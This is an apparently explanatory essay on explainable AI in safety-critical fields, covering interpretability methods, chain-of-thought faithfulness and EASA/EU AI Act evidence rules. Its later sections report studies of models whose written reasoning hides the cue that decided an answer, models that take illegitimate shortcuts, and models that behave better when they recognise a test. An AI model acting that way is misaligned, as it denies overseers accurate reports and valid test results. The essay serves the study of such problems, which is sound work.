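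People also need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 earlier studies, most of which never told participants the correct answers. When people working with an AI received explanations without this feedback, they performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of human or AI alone. When they received both, they performed 0.30 better, though the range of uncertainty included no benefit. No study had directly compared people with and without feedback, so the difference may have another cause. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and people still did no better with explanations and a confidence score than with the score alone.

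Feedback on whether a model was right is hard to arrange in safety-critical work, where it matters most. A crew that receives a braking estimate usually lands safely whether or not the estimate was accurate, and a doctor may learn the right diagnosis weeks later or never. If a network fails once in 10,000 hours, many operators will never see it fail. Simulator sessions with planted errors could give them experience with failures, and would also measure how many errors they catch.

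### False reassurance and the people behind the model

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that doctors cannot use current explanation methods to judge whether to trust a model's decision about an individual patient. If a heat map highlights part of a chest X-ray, the doctor still doesn't know whether the network responded to a shadow in the lung, the outline of the heart or a texture that means nothing to a person. Doctors tend to assume the network used whatever they would have looked for themselves, so the map reassures them even when it used something else.

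They therefore advise against requiring explanations before a model is used in medicine, and recommend validating it thoroughly on data from inside and outside the hospital. This is close to London's position, but it depends on the available explanation methods being weak, so a better method could in principle overturn it. *To explain or not to explain?* also warns, as London does, that doctors may mistake associations for causes, a danger that better methods would not remove.

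The trials mostly support Ghassemi and colleagues' argument about doctors at the bedside. Replacing heat maps with readable models would not be enough to answer that argument, because the people who misjudged the three-bathroom flat could see the model's actual weights. The argument is weaker where a user can quickly check the stated reason.

Defenders of explanation reply that it mainly helps developers and auditors. In the flat-price experiments, for example, the researchers wanted a case on which the model would fail. They looked at its weights, saw that it gave bathrooms too much weight, and invented a flat with too many of them. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. But showing participants that same weight made them less likely to correct the error.

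Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers and auditors, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. But experts can also rely on a model too much. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much before deployment, and the tests with planted shortcuts showed that an explanation can easily miss a fault that nobody suspects. Unlike a doctor with a patient waiting, an auditor whose suspicions are raised by an explanation has time to alter the input, run the network again and see whether the output changes.

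## Can a language model's internals or stated reasoning serve as the explanation?

An auditor of a language model has more to examine than a heat map. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before each diagnosis, and newer models also work as agents, carrying out long computer tasks by themselves. Feature attribution can score every word in a doctor's question, but the scores don't show how the model got from the question to the diagnosis. To find out, researchers study the numbers inside the network and the text the model writes before it answers.

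Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal numbers produce its behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

### Rewriting activations as features

At each position in a text, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called activations, one for each unit in the layer. A unit seldom has a single meaning and may respond to several unrelated concepts, probably because the network has to represent more concepts than it has units. Labelling the units one by one therefore doesn't work.

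A sparse autoencoder is a second network that engineers train afterwards to rewrite the activations $h$ as a sum of learned directions:

$$h \approx z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + \dots + z_md_m$$

Each direction $d_i$ is called a feature, and $z_i$ is how strongly it is present. There are usually several times as many features as numbers in $h$, but for any one input nearly all the $z_i$ are zero. Training minimises

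$$\Big\lVert h - \sum_i z_id_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features at once. Another program then collects the texts in which a feature is most active and proposes a label for that feature.

Here is an invented example with only two activations. While a model reads a question about medicine for a kidney patient, they are (1.25, 1.6). The autoencoder has three features: "kidney disease" with direction (1, 0), "drug dose" with direction (0, 1), and "lower dose for kidney disease" with direction (0.6, 0.8). Two possible descriptions are:

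| Features used | Left over | Penalty with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × "lower dose for kidney disease" | (0.05, 0) | 0.40 |
| 1.25 × "kidney disease" and 1.6 × "drug dose" | Nothing | 0.57 |

Training favours the description with one feature, although it leaves a small remainder. The label is sensible, but the "kidney disease" feature is now off. An auditor who relied on that feature to find every question about kidney patients would miss this one. Barez and colleagues call this absorption. In one real case, a feature for words that start with S failed to respond to "short" because a feature for that word had come to include part of its direction.

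Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting values often share fewer than half their features. Both sets of features fit the activations, so the fit alone can't show which one corresponds to the network's own computation. In a badly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the features may hardly ever activate. When engineers already know which concept they want to detect, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples generally does better than a sparse autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts nobody has thought to look for.

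The part of a model's activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct can matter too. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction. The model then performed only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The missing part evidently contained something useful that the autoencoder's features don't describe.

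### Tracing a circuit and testing it

A list of active features describes one moment in the computation but doesn't show how one step leads to the next. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to fill in the steps. Each layer of a language model contains attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a block of units much like those in the braking network. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained substitutes for these blocks. Each substitute takes the input to a block and uses sparse features to approximate the outputs of that block and of the blocks in later layers.

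To explain the response to one prompt, the program runs the original model and records its attention patterns. It then runs the version with substitutes, keeping those patterns fixed and correcting for the substitutes' errors. The result is nearly a weighted sum, so the program can calculate how much each feature contributed to each later feature and draw the largest contributions as a graph.

Lindsey and colleagues used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

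A graph like this is a hypothesis that researchers can test by intervening in the network. When they replaced the activity of the Texas features with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that the Texas features affect the answer rather than merely accompanying the computation.

Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether a claimed mechanism is necessary (removing it removes the behaviour), sufficient (it produces the behaviour on its own) and specific (it affects little else). Real circuits rarely pass all three checks while also being small enough to read.

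It is hard to test whether a component is necessary for a behaviour because networks often have backup routes, and other parts may compensate when researchers remove it. A component can therefore contribute to a dangerous behaviour even if removing it doesn't change that behaviour.

### How much the accounts leave out

The model with substitutes matches the original exactly only because of the corrections, which are unexplained. In a small model with 18 layers, the substitutes without corrections or recorded attention gave the same most likely next token as the original on only about half the prompts. Researchers have published little about how this share changes in larger models.

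Circuits for particular behaviours do better. Barez and colleagues report that they typically account for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour. But researchers tend to choose behaviours on which their method works. Lindsey and colleagues reported that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Circuit tracing also holds attention fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to one part of a patient's record and ignored another.

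Training the substitutes also takes a lot of computing. For Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model, it took about 3,844 hours of processing time on H100 AI chips, equivalent to running one chip for 160 days. The number of parameters in the substitutes grows roughly with the square of the number of layers in the model. A retrained model might need a new set of substitutes.

Even for tiny networks, explanations based on close study and experiments have needed revision. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of how small networks learned a type of algebra called group operations. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. Wu and colleagues then showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader one that included them.

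Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, like heat-map methods, are post-hoc because a separate program produces the explanation after training. Madsen and colleagues, who built Steerling-8B to avoid this, point out that a feature may reconstruct an activation without playing any part in the computation. Interventions partly address this problem by testing whether changing a feature changes the output. This is better evidence than a plausible label, but only for the prompts and features tested.

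Researchers have also tried to make models simpler through training. Gao and colleagues trained language models in which most weights are zero, which made the circuits for particular tasks much smaller. Barez and colleagues report that such models need far more computing power to train and are still difficult to keep readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

It's also uncertain how much these tools help an auditor. In a 2026 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave if its situation were different. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that saw only transcripts of its behaviour. There are also programs that describe activations in words. Another group found that some standard tests of these programs can be solved without access to the activations, so a good score is poor evidence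 that the program has read anything from the network.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it without special tools. One advantage over a heat map is that the text can be part of the computation that leads to the answer, because the model uses what it has already written as input for what it writes next.

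But a model's account of itself can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some features estimated the size of the sum, while others computed its last digit, 5. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, its reply described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The model gave this explanation after answering. Reasoning written before the answer might be more faithful, and researchers have a simple way to check part of it.

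The hint test checks whether a model's written reasoning mentions a cue that changed its answer. Suppose a model reads a patient's case and answers "heart failure". A tester submits the same case with an extra line stating that a senior colleague suspects pneumonia, and the answer changes to "pneumonia". Because answers can vary between runs, the tester has to repeat the comparison. If the change is consistent, the extra line caused it, and reasoning that cites the fever and the X-ray but not the colleague omits the deciding factor. If the answer changes in 40 of 100 cases and the reasoning mentions the cue in 10 of those 40, the score is 25%.

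Turpin and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they showed each model worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models began to favour A but gave other reasons for choosing it, almost never mentioning the pattern. Cues like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hints to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time, though both models are now old.

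These scores may understate how reliable written reasoning is on harder tasks. A model can follow a hint such as "the colleague suspects pneumonia" without working anything out. In 2025, researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested hints that took several steps to exploit, and the written reasoning nearly always showed the model exploiting them. A doctor might therefore learn more from a model's written reasoning about a complicated dose calculation than about a quick judgement that a colleague's opinion could sway.

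*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests newer models by removing one sentence of their reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changes. The test covered 16 models on school mathematics problems and on judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus and DeepSeek-V3.2, removing a sentence changed the answer less than 18% of the time. The paper calls such reasoning "decorative". Answers from models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning depended considerably more on the written reasoning. However, Grok-4's reasoning was less faithful with its reasoning mode on than off, at least when judging sentences.

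Removing one sentence is a form of occlusion, which can miss the importance of redundant information. If two sentences make the same point, removing either one alone has no effect, even when the answer depends on that point. Judging whether a sentence is positive is also so easy that a model hardly needs to write out its reasoning. The low figures are therefore good evidence that the written reasoning is often unnecessary for such tasks, but weaker evidence that it gives false reasons.

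Buyers will have trouble comparing the latest models on faithfulness. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results, but they measure and report faithfulness differently. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in separate research but doesn't report it systematically in its safety reports. Outsiders can do some of this work, and Mayne and colleagues have evaluated 18 leading models. *Transparency Disclosures* recommends, among other measurements, comparing scores before and after the later stages of training, which would show whether that training made the reasoning less faithful.

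Results for one model may not hold for the next. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Finding a fault and ruling one out

An incomplete explanation can still reveal a fault. If a model's stated reasoning cites an earlier patient's record, still in the conversation, as the basis for a dose, an engineer can remove that record and see whether the dose changes. The engineer can do this without knowing how often the model's reasoning omits such influences. The model's internal features can also provide leads, including some that the text wouldn't reveal.

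A talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found features that became more active during training meant to improve the model's behavior. Many of these features seemed to represent fake or suspicious content, so the model might have been behaving well partly because the tests looked artificial. When the researchers suppressed some of them, the model misbehaved more and mentioned less often that it was being tested. Suppressing features can disturb a model in other ways, so the result doesn't measure exactly how much recognizing the tests affected the model's behavior, but it gave the testers a specific reason to doubt their earlier results.

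Failing to find a fault is much less informative than finding one. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports that it found no circuit for deception. The circuit could be in the other 70%. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain fault, and that the analysis would detect the fault 30% of the time if it were there and raise a false alarm 1% of the time if it weren't. A positive finding would raise the chance of a fault from 10% to 77%, but a negative one would lower it only to 7.3%. For a negative finding to lower it to 0.1%, the analysis would have to catch more than 99% of such faults.

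Nobody can currently support a figure like that for a large language model. Researchers can estimate how often a method finds faults they have planted, but the earlier experiments with planted shortcuts suggest that this rate depends heavily on the type of fault. Barez and colleagues therefore want reports to state which parts of a model the team examined and with what tools. Others can check a claim that there is no such circuit only if it specifies where the team looked, such as among the most influential tenth of the connections.

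This is a problem for mechanistic interpretability, because one of the main reasons for wanting it is to prove that something is absent. Testing can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but if the capability doesn't appear, the testers may have asked the wrong questions. A complete account of the network would show whether the capability is there, but with a partial account the auditor, like the tester, still has to argue about what wasn't examined.

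### When a model recognises a test

A tester who counts failures assumes that the model will behave the same way in use. This is reasonable for the braking network, since none of its 15 inputs indicates whether a real aircraft is landing. A language model's input describes its whole situation, so the model may detect that it is being tested and may therefore behave differently in use.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied this in an earlier model, o3, in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. Alignment tests check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The share of these tests that o3 identified as alignment tests in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% during a part of its training that included no such tests.

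Telling a model that it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same statement barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

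Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose and telling it a wrong one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. This fits peralice's result, since the added line stated that the benchmark measured behaviour.

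The error can therefore go either way, but for safety the dangerous case is a model that does better when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a fraction $r$ of the test cases and makes no errors in those. In the other cases, and in use, it fails with probability $p$. The testers then see failures at a rate of only $(1-r)p$, so the number of failure-free trials they need rises from about $3/p$ to

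$$n \approx \frac{3}{(1-r)\,p}$$

Testers need about 3,000 trials to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000. If the model recognises 90% of the trials as tests, they need about 30,000, and if it recognises all of them, no number is enough.

Testers don't know $r$, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic looks for signs of this recognition in a model's internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in the company's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The 43% figure can't simply be used as $r$, since awareness may have affected harmless choices or even led to worse ones. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour,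 or in which direction, so readers can't adjust the test results for it.

Testers can also make tests more like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes simulating a new model's deployment using real conversations with a recent model, with identifying details removed. This gives the new model fewer signs that it is being tested, and the mix of requests is close to what it will receive in service. The method is less useful for emergencies, which are rare in past conversations. Testers would still have to invent most of those cases, and the model may find an invented emergency easier to recognise as a test.

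## What do regulators accept as evidence?

European aviation has unusually detailed guidance on which tests, proofs and explanations a company should submit if it wants to put a neural network on an aircraft. In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning, which sets numbered objectives for applicants. The paper isn't law, and EASA itself describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. But EASA can already apply the objectives to individual projects through special conditions, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's plan for writing binding rules, is also based on Issue 02.

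### Explanations for engineers and investigators

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It distinguishes between engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who want a detailed view of how the system works inside, and pilots, air traffic controllers and other operators, who want information they can use during a task.

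The first nine objectives concern engineers, certifiers and investigators:

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List the people other than operators who need explanations, with their roles and expertise | Document |
| EXP-02 | State what each of them needs explanations for | Document |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods of explaining the model or its outputs | Explanation |
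| EXP-04 | Make the system indicate how confident it is in an output | Confidence estimate |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay inside the operational design domain | Monitoring |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within the stated performance limits | Monitoring |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays at the stated level | Monitoring |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of this monitoring | Recording |
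| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, and provide a way to retrieve them | Recording |

Only EXP-03 calls for an account of how the network gets from an input to an output, and it sets no minimum for how faithful that account must be. EASA's examples for image networks include saliency maps, local approximations and images that most strongly activate a unit. EASA calls these illustrative because research is still changing the field.

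The other six technical objectives fit EASA's broad definition, since knowing that an input lay outside the tested domain helps an engineer understand why the output was wrong. These objectives are also easier to check than a heat map. But a company could meet all six without anyone finding out what the network relies on, so saying that EASA requires explainability can overstate what the objectives require.

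EASA wants recording to start automatically with the system and to capture enough for an investigator to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs. The data should be stored in crash-resistant memory so that they survive an accident, and the manufacturer should supply tools that convert them into a readable form. Airlines would use the same kind of data to watch for unexpected behaviour, and manufacturers would use it to check whether conditions in service were drifting away from those in the training data.

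An investigator can rerun the same network on the recorded inputs and apply explanation methods invented after the aircraft was approved. Recording the inputs therefore makes it possible to explain the network's behavior later, even if nobody understood the network in advance.

### Why learning assurance comes first

EASA calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system, but says explainability "is impractical" without confidence in the model's performance. According to EASA, that confidence requires learning assurance, the controlled process of collecting data, training and testing.

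The braking network shows why this order makes sense. Suppose an explanation indicates that an aircraft's weight strongly affects the estimate. An engineer would find that reasonable, because weight can affect how quickly an aircraft stops. Only the data records would reveal the hypothetical link between heavy aircraft and wet runways, so without them a reviewer can't tell whether the network is using weight properly or as a shortcut.

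Explanations are supposed to help learning assurance in return. EASA lists three goals for them: strengthening the link between inputs and outputs, detecting leftover bias, and helping to show the absence of unintended behaviour. The third goal is the hardest to meet, as the experiments with planted shortcuts showed.

EASA also treats explaining a model separately from monitoring it when an approved system changes. If a manufacturer moves an approved network to a different on-board computer, EASA doesn't expect new training evidence or a new choice of explanation methods. But the objectives on confidence, monitoring and recording apply again, because they depend on the equipment around the network.

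### What operators should learn

Ten more objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-19, concern operators. How much explanation they call for depends on how much authority the system has. At Level 1A, where a system only improves what a person perceives, EASA sees no need for more explanation than an ordinary instrument provides. From Level 1B, where a system suggests a decision such as a diversion to another airport, the person needs grounds for judging the suggestion. At Level 3B there is no operator, so nobody needs an explanation during the flight.

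EASA wants explanations to be short during an emergency or delayed until it is over. If a system can lower the landing gear, it should inform the crew before doing so, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. EASA also counts training as a form of explanation, since crews who know how a system works can often infer why it did something.

EASA suggests that trust should be one of the factors that determine how detailed an explanation is, because someone who trusts the system may accept less detail. This fits poorly with the experiments on human reliance. People who trust a system too much are the most likely to miss its errors, so a designer who followed this advice could give the least information to the operators who most need a reason to check.

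The EASA objective closest to faithfulness is EXP-17, a single sentence under which applicants should ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA suggests ways of meeting the six objectives before it, which cover matters such as clarity, detail and timing, but suggests none for EXP-17.

### The cap on critical uses

EASA said in 2024 that it would initially accept no components that use supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, at Levels A and B on aircraft. It also excluded them from Levels 1 and 2 in air traffic management, the strictest of that field's four software levels. It would accept unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, only at Level D on aircraft and Level 4 in air traffic management.

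EASA set the cap because operational experience was limited and there were no accepted ways to meet some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. For unsupervised learning, it singled out the bounds on how well a model generalises. It did not cite opacity, so a faithful explanation of a network would not by itself make the network eligible for Levels A and B. As worded, the cap also covers readable models learned from data. An engineer might get around this by reading the learned rules, justifying each one as a requirement and programming them by hand, which would make the result conventional software. EASA reports that some applicants are already moving towards AI based on explicit knowledge because of strict standards.

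EASA's later documents appear to keep a cap on how critical an AI system may be. EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It told Halldale that the proposal initially sets such a cap and rules out continued learning in safety-related systems. EASA mentioned no change to the permitted levels in its announcement of Proposed Issue 03, the June 2026 draft of the concept paper.

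Issue 03 may offer a way around the cap, though. According to an online essay on its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an EASA board could lower a system's assurance level by one if the applicant demonstrates that the system makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures. If the 2024 levels still apply, this could bring some Level B functions down to Level C, where EASA accepts supervised learning. The applicant would argue for the reduction using measured safety benefits, so explanation would again play a minor part.

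None of this is binding yet. EASA still had to answer comments on its November 2025 proposal when Ryan reported on it in September. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would connect the general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. Comments on Issue 03 closed on 12 August.

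### The AI Act and the road vehicle standards

EASA wrote its proposal in response to the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers many industries. Three of the Act's articles on high-risk systems matter most here:

- Article 13, on transparency, requires a system to be clear enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations. They must cover the system's ability to provide information that explains its output only "where applicable".
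- Article 14, on human oversight, requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, disregard its output and stop it.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The instructions must state the accuracy and how the provider measured it.

The EU AI Act mainly requires information about the system. A supplier could disclose a network's error rates, tested conditions and known weaknesses without explaining how the weights produce an output. Article 86 comes closest to giving a right to an explanation. It entitles people affected by certain high-risk decisions to learn the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it excludes safety components of critical infrastructure such as power supply.

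Under the Act, these requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to a list of high-risk uses, which includes safety components in power and water supply, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

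Articles 13 to 15 of the EU AI Act don't apply directly to aircraft or cars. Under Article 108, future aviation rules must take them into account, so EASA is writing its own version. In a paper for other aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA described transparency and explainability as the information people need to understand a system's "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs". An applicant could provide much of this information without interpreting the network's weights.

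Road vehicle standards come closer to requiring an explanation of the model. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but cannot handle the situation, such as a camera that cannot cope with glare. According to Fresz and colleagues, it recommends analysing the interpretability of machine learning software to show that decisions are based on relevant data rather than artefacts. Manufacturers can make this analysis a pass-or-fail criterion in their tests. ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, centres on a structured safety argument and lets developers choose much of the evidence for it.

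| Document | Explanation of the model | Information about the system | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's Issue 02 | Expected, with no threshold for faithfulness | Expected | Guidance |
| AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Only where applicable | Required | Law, with delayed dates |
| ISO 21448 | Recommended | Required, as a specification of the function and its limits | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Optional evidence | Required, as part of the safety argument | Voluntary specification |

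ISO 21448 recommends interpretability analysis most directly, but a network that passes the analysis may still have learned a shortcut that the chosen method can't detect.

### Evidence that conforms and evidence that is correct

Fresz and colleagues wanted to know whether people who work on certification find explanations useful. From January to March 2024 they interviewed 15 experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, all with some knowledge of both AI and certification. They recruited them through their own professional networks. The interviews covered past projects, the use of explanations in certification and future developments. Two researchers then sorted the answers into themes.

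The experts had successfully used explanation methods to find errors, check during development whether a model was plausible, and understand data better. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* gives an example from aviation, in which a network trained to detect aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training pictures included the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor sits on a triangular, roughly cone-shaped pylon. An engineer who knows this can add pictures of cones or other helicopters and test the network again.

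The experts were far less confident that explanations could show that a system is safe. Some expected explanations to have little influence on certification, because performance thresholds matter more or explanation methods are not robust enough for complex systems. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, wanted them as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Nearly all doubted that anyone could truly measure explainability, at least without studying users.

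Both views are consistent with the same experience, because one real fault justifies a repair, but approval requires a claim about all remaining faults.

Two of the experts pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of a standard, but generally assume that the evidence itself is correct. No established process tests that assumption. A dishonest manufacturer could always falsify a test report, but a manufacturer that uses an explanation method may submit false evidence in good faith.

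With the wet-runway shortcut, Shapley values with joint sampling give half the credit to the runway's surface even if the network uses only the aircraft's weight. A manufacturer could therefore report every required item (the method, the baseline and the software version), make no calculation errors, and still wrongly conclude that the network responds to wet runways as intended. A certifier who only checks whether the report is complete would accept that conclusion.

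Fresz and colleagues see two possible solutions. Manufacturers could guarantee that their explanations are correct, which they can hardly do with current methods, or certifiers could examine how the explanations were produced, which would require much more expertise in AI. A third would be for authorities to apply a principle from EASA's September 2026 paper to explanation programs. EASA wants AI-based tools to be qualified, meaning formally shown to be dependable, when a safety-related activity relies on their output without independent checks. The manufacturer would have to run the explanation program on networks with known faults, including the wet-runway shortcut, and report how many the program found.

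The study's experts came from one region and from the researchers' own contacts, and they spoke before much of the current guidance existed. Fresz and colleagues argue that more interviews would have added little because opinions had converged, but people who know the same researchers may share the same views. The point about conformity is stronger than the count of opinions because it depends on how certification works, not on how many experts mentioned it.

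### Evidence for a braking-distance network

Runway overrun warning systems are a realistic test of these requirements. The British aviation regulator's *26.205 Runway overrun awareness and alerting systems* requires them on large commercial aeroplanes that received their first certificate of airworthiness in 2026 or later. The system must alert the crew, in flight and on the ground, when the aircraft is at risk of running off the end of the runway. The rule doesn't specify how to calculate this risk. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois wrote that such systems might be the first AI applications EASA approves.

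Suppose a manufacturer wants to use a neural network for the calculation. The network only supports a warning, it doesn't change in service, and the safety assessment has assigned it Level C. The manufacturer has raised all its estimates by a fixed margin to prevent under-estimates. This is a possible list of evidence, not an official one:

| Evidence | What it would establish | What it rests on |
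|---|---|---|
| 1. Comparison of the physics model with measured landings | How accurate the reference is | Testing |
| 2. Comparison of the training data with the operational design domain | Whether any conditions are missing | Data records |
| 3. 300,000 new simulated landings without an under-estimate | A low rate of under-estimates, compared with the physics model | Testing |
| 4. A solver's check that worse brakes never shorten the estimate | Where the network breaks this rule | Proof |
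| 5. Comparison of the on-board code with the trained network | That installation has not changed the estimates | Testing |
| 6. An uncertainty range for each estimate, checked on separate landings | How far the estimate may be wrong | Testing |
| 7. A check that each input lies inside the domain | That the crew gets no estimate for untested conditions | Monitoring |
| 8. A backup calculation wherever the network breaks the brake rule | That known faults can't reach the crew | Proof and monitoring |
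| 9. Scores for each input over many landings | Whether the network seems to rely on something improper | Explanation |
| 10. Verified explanations of selected warnings | Which readings are enough to cause a warning | Explanation and proof |
| 11. A recorder for inputs, estimates and the network's version | What happened on a particular landing | Monitoring |
| 12. Crew procedures for a missing or doubtful estimate | That the crew knows what to do without the network | Training |

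Item 1 comes from two extra objectives that EASA sets for surrogates. The applicant should establish how accurate the reference model is and identify any uncertainty that the surrogate adds. Without item 1, item 3 would show only that the network agrees with the physics model.

Item 3 is practical because the physics model supplies the right answers. At one second per landing, one computer could work through 300,000 landings in about three and a half days. If it found no under-estimates, the 3/*p* rule would support a claim, with 95% confidence, of fewer than 1 under-estimate in 100,000 landings. If flights last two hours on average, that is fewer than 1 in 200,000 flight hours, which is within the numerical limit for a major failure even if every under-estimate counts as a major failure. The landings must follow the mix expected in service, and the manufacturer can't reuse any that it used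 to set the margin.

Only items 9 and 10 depend on explanation. Without them, the manufacturer would fail to meet EXP-03 and would lose a chance to notice that the network relied on weight instead of the runway's surface, but the failure rate, the proof about brakes and the monitors would be unaffected. For this network, engineers could also catch that fault through item 2, which would show that the data contained no light aircraft on wet runways. The physics model could then produce as many of these landings as they wanted for training and testing.

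The crew might not need an explanation either. A warning that only draws attention to a danger would probably count as Level 1A, for which EASA requires nothing beyond the usual rules for cockpit displays. If the same network controlled the brakes, a failure could be serious enough for Level A or B, and EASA would reject the network under the 2024 cap however well the manufacturer could explain it.

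The list would be different for a network that finds the runway with a camera, because items 3 and 4 depend on the physics model and on inputs with clear meanings. The manufacturer would have to rely more on item 9, although attribution methods have done poorly on images.
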